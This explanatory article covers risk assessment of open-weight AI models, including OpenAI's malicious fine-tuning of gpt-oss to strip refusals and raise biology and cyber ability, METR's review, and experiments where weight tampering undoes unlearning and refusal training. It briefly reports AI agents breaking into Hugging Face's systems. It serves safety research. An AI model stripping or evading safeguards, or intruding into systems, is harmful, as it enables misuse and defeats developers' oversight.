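# Risk evaluation of open-weight and fine-tuned AI models compared with closed frontier systems

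## Why open weights and fine-tuning change a risk assessment

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives others access only through a service it controls, such as a chat application or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, usually assess a new model's dangers assuming that they will keep running this service, monitoring how people use it and correcting problems. They lose this control if they publish the weights, and lose some of it if they let customers fine-tune the model.

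Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives adaptation to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and even Meta's older Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at early-2024 rental prices, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of that spending for free. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that people can also modify a model without new data by storing its weights less precisely to save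 memory, removing some of them, or merging it with other models.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that sets few conditions. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. Meta, for example, published code for running its Llama models but not for training them, and its licence restricts their use. For a risk assessment, the licence terms matter less than the fact that the weights can be downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models, which the licence explicitly forbade.

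### The steps of a frontier risk assessment

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies name specific threats, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and commit to checking whether a model is close to being able to enable catastrophic harm. If it is, they add protection. METR later extended the comparison to twelve developers, including Meta. Counting the final judgement and monitoring after release, the procedure has six steps, and some depend on control of the model much more than others.

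| Step | What the developer does | Does it need control of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Names who might do harm with the model, how, and with what resources | No |
| Capability threshold | Sets the level of ability at which the model needs stronger protection | No, though some proposals would set it lower for open models |
| Capability test | Measures how close the model comes to that level | Not for the first test, but yes for testing every later version |
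| Safeguards | Trains the model to refuse, filters requests and answers, vets and bans users, guards the weights against theft | Yes, except for the refusals, which stay in the weights and which others can alter |
| Residual risk | Judges what danger remains once the safeguards count | Yes, wherever the judgement relies on safeguards around the model |
| Monitoring after release | Watches for misuse, closes accounts, repairs faults, withdraws the model | Yes |

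Securing model weights against theft is one of the main protections in these policies. A developer who publishes the weights is deliberately giving outsiders the access that this protection is meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose much the same risks as published ones.

An update to the first edition of the safety report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), sorts the defences against misuse into four layers: training, filters around the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist harm and recover from it. Each layer can stop misuse that another lets through. After the weights are published, the training layer remains, but other people can alter it. Society's resilience also remains, while filters and monitoring survive only where somebody chooses to run them. Many people use open models through commercial hosting companies, which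 know what they are hosting, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers could arrange some monitoring with them. According to NTIA, the largest models also tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests and other legal measures more effective against them than against a model that fits on a laptop.

The company that built a hosted model can monitor its use and act on what it finds. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes how Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen any of this activity.

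No one can undo the release of a model's weights. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers share open models, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual misusers. But people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on directly. The French company Mistral initially released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Faults are also harder to fix after release. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

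Assessing risk before release matters much more for an open-weight model. If the developer of a hosted model misjudges its risks, they can correct the mistake after release. Once weights are published, the pre-release assessment has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including against fine-tuning methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Hosted system, released weights, modified version

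A model evaluation may test the hosted system, the released weights or a modified version. Testing the hosted system measures what a user can get past its refusals, filters and account checks combined. The released weights come without those filters and account checks, so testing them measures only the model's trained behaviour. A modified version may differ from both in what it refuses and what it can do, so a good result for the original does not carry over to it. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Since nobody can test every modified version in advance, testers can instead build and test the most harmful version they can before release, an approach known as malicious fine-tuning.

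A hypothetical example shows how much open weights can change a risk assessment. Suppose that, without safeguards, a closed model can solve 60 of 100 harmful test tasks and a new open-weight model can solve 40. If the closed model's host blocks nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded, misusers can complete 6 tasks with it. If they can remove the open model's safeguards without reducing its ability, they can complete 40 tasks with that model, even though it is the weaker of the two. If its developer had kept the weights closed and hosted the model behind equally effective safeguards, misusers could have completed only 4.

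If a hosted model can solve *C* tasks and its safeguards stop a share *b* of the attempts, *C*(1 − *b*) remain. By this crude count, a weaker open model that solves *O* tasks without its safeguards carries more residual risk whenever *O* is larger than *C*(1 − *b*). If *O* is 40 and *C* is 60, the open model carries more residual risk when the host stops more than a third of the attempts.

The result therefore depends mostly on *b*, and real hosts may not reach nine out of ten. The 2025 update reports that skilled attackers, given ten tries, still got past safeguards about half the time. That figure comes from tests of prompt injection (inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards), so it is only a rough guide to misuse in general. If *b* were one half, the closed model in the example would yield 30 tasks and its advantage over the open one would shrink to 10. Hosted fine-tuning can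 also lower *b*, since customers have used such services to train safeguards away. The count also leaves out how many people try, how harmful each task is, and what physical obstacles they face.

### Marginal risk

A decision about whether to publish a model depends on both its residual risk and what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. To establish it, an analyst has to name the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, show evidence of what open models add, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded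 that those studies were not enough by themselves to establish an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

The same paper examines two cases and reaches opposite conclusions. It judges the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and is now dated. The paper judges the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop, and had already done so with documented harm.

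NTIA adopted a similar but stricter definition. In its report, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones, exceeds the risk from smaller AI models and non-AI technologies, and comes from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

The choice of comparison matters a lot, which becomes clear if the invented example also includes an older open model that solves 36 of the 100 tasks.

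| Baseline (all numbers invented) | Tasks solved | Difference made by the new open model, which solves 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing open model | 36 | +4 |
| Closed model, before its safeguards count | 60 | −20 |
| Closed model, with safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts | 6 | +34 |
| The new model itself, hosted behind equally good safeguards | 4 | +36 |

Opponents of the release can correctly cite 36, while supporters can correctly cite 4 or even a negative number. The −20 is the least useful of the four figures because it counts abilities that are mostly out of misusers' reach. It is fair to ask how much the developer could withhold by hosting the model instead, but the answer is +36 only if the older open model doesn't exist. Misusers will use the best tool they can get, so when the older model is already available, hosting the new one keeps only 4 more tasks from them. Kapoor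 and colleagues also warn against the opposite error of assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

Even the +4 needs careful interpretation, because it is a difference between totals and the two open models may not solve the same tasks. The number of newly possible tasks could range from four, if the new model solves everything the old one did, to forty, if the two lists do not overlap. An evaluator should check which tasks are new and whether one of them was the last obstacle in a longer plan.

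Small differences also add up. If ten releases in a row each complete 4 more tasks than the best open model before them, open models go from 36 tasks to 76 even though no single release looked alarming. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem in general terms. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the situation in a chosen year, would reveal the total increase. NTIA likewise warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

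### Benefits, and the decision to release

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk alone cannot settle whether to publish a model's weights, because it leaves out the benefits of release. The clearest benefit is to research. Outside researchers need the weights for much of the work on how models function internally and how they fail. They also need models to remain available, because companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat an experiment on them. Filters on hosted models rule out some studies, such as simulations of human behaviour that have to include toxic speech. When more people can examine a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed, and research into the sources of a model's biases needs the training data as well as the weights.

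Open models also have more everyday benefits. A clinic or a bank can run one on its own computers without sending its records to another company. Developers who could not afford to train a leading model can build on an open one.

An incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, illustrates how open weights can help defenders. CBS News reports that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with hosted frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. By the company's account, they finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials were sent outside the company during the analysis. Hugging Face's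 business depends on open models, so it has an interest in drawing this lesson, but the problem is real. Hosts could reduce it by approving known defenders in advance, but a victim would still have to send its secrets to an outside firm.

Companies disagree about how far the example generalises. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatory companies and organisations by early August, argues that open models broaden defensive capability and let many teams find and repair weaknesses. It also concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and did not sign, replied that it had never sought a ban on open weights and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good, but that broad access may just as well favour attackers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said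 that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both sides have money at stake. They may both be right about different threats, because a defender with a good model can patch software within days, but nothing comparable exists for a new pathogen.

NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights or ruling out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set beforehand, and act when a threshold is crossed. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025, but the report's central problem remains. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a release was dangerous may arrive only afterwards, when restrictions are least effective. NTIA hoped to gain time by using current closed models to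 anticipate what open models will later be able to do. Bengio and colleagues say that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers who plan to publish weights should run the tests used for closed models, and then further tests that account for how others could change the weights by fine-tuning.

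## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before releasing its weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has about 117 billion weights and fits on one data-centre graphics processor, while the smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how, before the release, the company tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b it could.

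*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss by malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, so it measured what the model could do without them after further training in a dangerous field. The developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated misuse by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

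### The two questions OpenAI asked

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model needs stronger protection. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

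The unmodified gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High in all three categories. OpenAI then asked whether adversaries could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement because it considered the model far from High in that category and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

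OpenAI assessed whether gpt-oss reached High by comparing the most dangerous version it could make with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. If that version was less capable than o3, it should also be below High. To answer the question about open models, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after releasing the weights.

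OpenAI assumed the adversary would be a group with strong training software, knowledge of machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The group could train gpt-oss substantially further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

### Biology

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a model a high score on the tasks it attempts. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. OpenAI then trained this version further on biology material and on using a web browser, which had raised scores on such tests in the company's earlier work. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols,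 so OpenAI added training material for that skill.

OpenAI's own tests covered four kinds of task. A multiple-choice test measured tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. Long-form questions covered the five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. In ProtocolQA's 108 questions, the model had to work out how to fix a serious error inserted into a published laboratory procedure. The new TroubleshootingBench had similar questions about 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

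The scores below come from a summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the website Paper Notes. The expert baselines come from Wallace and colleagues and the model card.

| Test (% correct) | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss tuned for biology | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
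| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 (refuses) | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Removing the refusals made by far the largest difference, but only on the long-form questions. Nearly all of the gain in tacit knowledge came from browsing. The extra biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points to the scores the model already achieved with a browser and no refusals. The tuned model scored well below both o3 and the experts on the two protocol tests.

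The tacit knowledge row is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model beat o3 by one point, but o3 is ahead in both the summary and OpenAI's model card. OpenAI ran the paper's tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's tests on the release version, so small differences between the two sets of results are to be expected.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, also tested the model. On its four automated tests, the worst-case versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. In its model card, OpenAI concludes from all this work that the tuned model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Most of OpenAI's biology tests support that claim, but SecureBio's automated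 tests do not.

The tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model tested, and its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other open models or given them browsers in its tests. When Wallace and colleagues made the fairest comparison, using the released gpt-oss without browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

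### Cybersecurity

For the cyber version, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player finds hidden text by exploiting a deliberately flawed program or system. The model could use a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with known solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. It also used five cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence.

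The tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges. The original gpt-oss did about as well as the tuned model, within the margin of error, so the training had barely helped. No model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints.

Wallace and colleagues offer several explanations. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. The tuned model skipped browsing 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

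In this field, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model. Its finding that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do therefore applies only to biology.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method as outside reviewers. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which the company considered confidential, but METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

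METR first saw a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The test results in these documents came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried the method first. Reviewers could also question OpenAI's researchers in a one-hour session. METR later read the published paper, which contained the results for gpt-oss.

METR could recommend additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, but only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of publishing it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the imagined adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, which would give others a more capable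 starting point.

METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI switched to a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. It also added the training material on protocol errors, defined its imagined adversary more clearly, and reported separately how much of the improvement came from removing refusals. METR says OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, although METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers.

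OpenAI also rejected some recommendations. One reviewer wanted it to let the model make several attempts and pick the best one in every evaluation. OpenAI had already tried this in part and expected a full rerun to add little. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it provided information no other test did.

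METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI addressed it only in part. The company first described its decision as a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology, registered in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

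METR's account gives some support to the claim that OpenAI made a serious effort to bring out the model's capabilities. But METR could not independently confirm that the result was below High, because it could not see where OpenAI set that threshold.

### Could others make the model more dangerous?

OpenAI had better training software than most attackers will have, and data that takes expertise to assemble. It also tried several ways to improve the model's performance further, with little success. In biology, having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods raised the score by more than four percentage points. The model had already been trained extensively before release, so few easy improvements may have remained.

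An attacker could also make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help on the professional challenges by fitting a curve to the existing results. In their formula, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *n* = *k*ᵅ. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is one half, 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones, because the model tends to fail in the same way. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

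These results make a large, immediate jump in capability unlikely, but they do not rule out larger gains later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agents also had only basic tools. Other researchers had already improved results in cybersecurity with software that tracks an agent's progress and divides work among several agents. gpt-oss often failed by mismanaging its time and abandoning good approaches. OpenAI's training did not fix these problems, but software of this kind might help with them.

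OpenAI also left largely untested what an adversary could gain by training gpt-oss on the biology material missing from its original training data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and cut some biology datasets by about half. To judge how much restoring this material might help, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. The two performed similarly on biology after OpenAI had trained both to stop refusing. This suggests that restoring the data would bring no quick gain, but also that removing it had protected little. Wallace and colleagues still list training on the filtered documents as a possible way to raise capability further.

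*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such tests as necessary before an open-weight release, but it lists many ways to change a model besides fine-tuning, including merging it with other models and training it to imitate another model. Some of these changes mainly weaken refusals, which OpenAI had already assumed would be removed. Others could add abilities, especially as stronger models become available to imitate.

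OpenAI's result is therefore best understood as an estimate of what a capable group could do with gpt-oss soon after August 2025. The test could include only methods known at the time, so the result cannot be an upper limit on what people could do with copies of the model later. In the model card, OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its cyber results are likely lower bounds on what the model can do.

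### Is o3 a sound ceiling?

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 is itself well below the High threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered o3 well below High, and no model could complete even the easier cyber ranges on its own.

In biology, the margin was smaller. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it had exceeded the expert baselines on three of four earlier biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which is why METR concentrated on it. On that test, o3 was close to the median expert's score of 42%, though further from the 54% baseline. On the new TroubleshootingBench, o3 also fell short, scoring 32.2% against the experts' 36.4%, a difference of about two questions out of 52. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that it treated as High in biology.

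If o3 was just below High and the tuned gpt-oss matched it on SecureBio's tests, the tuned model might also have been just below High. OpenAI's own tests suggested it was further below, but outsiders cannot tell how far without the thresholds. Strong scores may also overstate the danger, because most of the tests used harmless questions as substitutes for steps in an attack, gpt-oss cannot process images, and answering written questions is different from doing laboratory work. For the same reasons, the tests cannot show precisely how much a novice would gain.

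Another problem is that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a biology version of o3 that did not refuse. This makes sense for comparing capabilities, and Wallace and colleagues justify it as an upper estimate of what people might extract from o3 by evading its safeguards. It is much less useful for estimating the additional risk of publishing weights, because people who wanted to misuse o3 still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. A weaker open model can give misusers more than a stronger closed one, as in the invented example from the background.

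### When the baseline rises with each release

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because small gains add up over a series of releases. In the invented example, the new open model raised the total from 36 tasks to 40. If two more developers each added four tasks, the total would reach 48. That would be too dangerous to publish if experts had set the limit at 45.

| Release (all numbers invented) | Tasks solved | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original 36 | Below the limit of 45? |
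|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | +4 | +4 | Yes |
| Second | 44 | +4 | +8 | Yes |
| Third | 48 | +4 | +12 | No |

Each developer could truthfully say that withholding its model would keep only four tasks from misusers, yet the third release passes the limit.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their results have margins of error several percentage points wide, so a gain of four tasks in a hundred might not show up clearly. Successive developers could then each report that their model was no better than the previous one.

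The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first, the company mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally performed better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It then concluded that these newer models were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of open models in biology. OpenAI was right to include them if it wanted to know what its release would add, but they made the release easier to justify even though gpt-oss had not become any safer.

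In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI based its approach on a standard that keeps changing, tied it to internal frameworks and faced no external oversight. Outside reviewers did influence the tests, but none had any power over the release. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. Those developers could cite gpt-oss as one of the models already available.

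OpenAI can reasonably reply that marginal risk was one of several inputs. It also asked whether the tuned model reached the High threshold, which does not depend on how capable other open models are. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 45 would stop the third release despite its small gain. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any obvious jump, so they recommend considering absolute risk. They also say test results were only part of the evidence for the final decision.

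This reply works only if the limit does not change. OpenAI has not published its limit and decides through a holistic process, so outsiders cannot check whether it applies the same standard to later models. OpenAI's limit also does not bind other companies. If one of them published the model that solves 48 tasks, OpenAI's fixed limit would still count against releasing a similar model, but withholding it would no longer prevent people from getting that capability. Developers would then be under pressure to decide by the marginal comparison.

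### After the release

Modified versions of gpt-oss that do not refuse requests appeared soon after its release, and Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of them. OpenAI had planned for this, and it confirms that measuring the released model's refusals would have revealed little about its worst case. A model that stops refusing has not necessarily gained new abilities, so the existence of these versions does not show that the prediction about High was wrong. A fair test of that prediction would require measuring the most capable modified versions on the same tasks.

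The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says in its abstract that the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss was limited. The 2025 abstract said only that the results contributed to the decision to release it. The conclusion concerns one model and the alternatives available in August 2025. Developers have since published far stronger open models, so anyone looking for the most capable model to misuse has little reason to choose gpt-oss. A developer who repeats OpenAI's comparison today would measure its model against a much higher baseline.

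Wallace and colleagues expected this kind of progress, writing that even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace. A developer could then use malicious fine-tuning to find out whether a model was too dangerous to publish, but this would not make the model safer. They therefore called for ways to prevent users from training a model for particular harmful tasks, and for more investment in society's defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and other serious threats.

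## Experiments on whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

OpenAI assumed in its test of gpt-oss that attackers would remove the model's refusals, but refusal training is only one of the safeguards developers can build into a model's weights. Researchers have also tried to erase dangerous knowledge from finished models, to make models resist later fine-tuning, and to leave dangerous material out of the training data. If one of these methods survived changes to the weights, developers could publish weights and still claim some protection. Several research groups have tested this by attacking the safeguards, mostly on small models.

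### What prompts cannot reveal

Most safety tests send prompts to a model and record its worst answers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that the worst answer testers find is only a lower bound on the worst answer the model can give. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, and they cannot tell from the results how much more harmful, if at all, the model's answers to the other prompts could be.

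Prompt tests also leave the weights unchanged. Someone who has downloaded a model can change its weights as well as choose the prompt, so the worst answer they can get is at least as bad as the worst answer from the original weights. In a tampering test, testers change either the weights or the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt, and then measure what the model will do.

Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to the way engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load. Tampering exceeds the expected load for a hosted model, because ordinary users cannot reach the weights, but it is part of normal use for an open-weight model. A tampering test still gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since testers try only some of the possible changes, but the bound is more useful if tampering brings out more than prompts do.

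Developers had rarely run such tests before 2025. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no sign in public documents that developers of open models were comprehensively checking what their models could do once someone removed the safeguards. They published software for testing a model with and without its safeguards a few weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

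Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The team saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

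They then attacked every version in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts, some written in ordinary language and others found by automated search. Of the six tampering attacks, two disturbed the model's internal activity, one removed some of its weights and three fine-tuned it. The table gives results for five of the eight methods, using the best version from each.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before any attack (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
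|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting, resisted prompt attacks much better than tampering attacks. The method scrambles the model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. It lowered the model's score from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised the score by only two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have underestimated the model's worst case by 38 points.

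The model trained with TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) revealed the least dangerous knowledge under tampering, but the training left it barely able to hold a conversation. Che and colleagues account for such damage with a score that subtracts the loss of general usefulness from the drop on WMDP-Bio, then divides the result by the largest drop possible, which is the original score minus the 25 points expected from guessing. Circuit breaking reduced WMDP-Bio by 44 points and usefulness by 1, so it scores (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. TAR reduced WMDP-Bio by 42 points but usefulness by 38, so it scores (42 − 38)/45, or 0.09. The TAR model failed dangerous questions largely because it failed most questions, so a developer would not want to release it.

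Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and at most 128 examples. The attacks recovered over 30 points on WMDP-Bio against every unlearning method that had kept the model useful. Against six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points. So little training could hardly have taught the model the subject from scratch, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

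The team ran a parallel experiment on refusals, using nine versions of the same Llama model that others had already fine-tuned. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with them. Tampering overcame the safeguards in all eight safety-trained versions.

### Predicting one attack from another, and the case of leaked weights

Che and colleagues found that the results of tampering tests are related to what prompts can achieve, which makes the tests more relevant to closed models. Across the 65 unlearned models, three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, so the attacks seem to exploit a few shared weaknesses. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two harmful fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks.

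As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own prompt attack, which the researchers building the defences could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Including tampering results also raised the correlation between predicted and actual results for the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83 when the team used four attacks as predictors.

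The results of removing weights, fine-tuning on harmless text and disturbing the model's internal activity correlated with the results of the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on harmful material usually recovered more than any prompt did, so it is better suited to giving a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might achieve.

The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because all of them descend from one small model and most are snapshots from the same few training runs. In the refusal experiment, which included only nine models, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, although tampering did correlate well with a commercial attack carried out over several turns of conversation. It is unclear whether the relationship holds for models hundreds of times larger.

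The developer of a closed model already has the weights, so it can run tampering tests before launch to check for anything that prompt tests may have missed. The results also matter if the weights are stolen. If a developer has used unlearning and then reports that its model knows little dangerous biology, prompt tests can support that claim only while the model is available solely through the developer's service. Someone who stole the weights of the circuit-breaking model in the table could raise its score to 66% with a little fine-tuning, so an assessment of the harm from a leak should start from a figure near 66% or 70% rather than 26%. The same applies, to a lesser degree, when a company lets customers fine-tune a hosted model.

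### TamperBench

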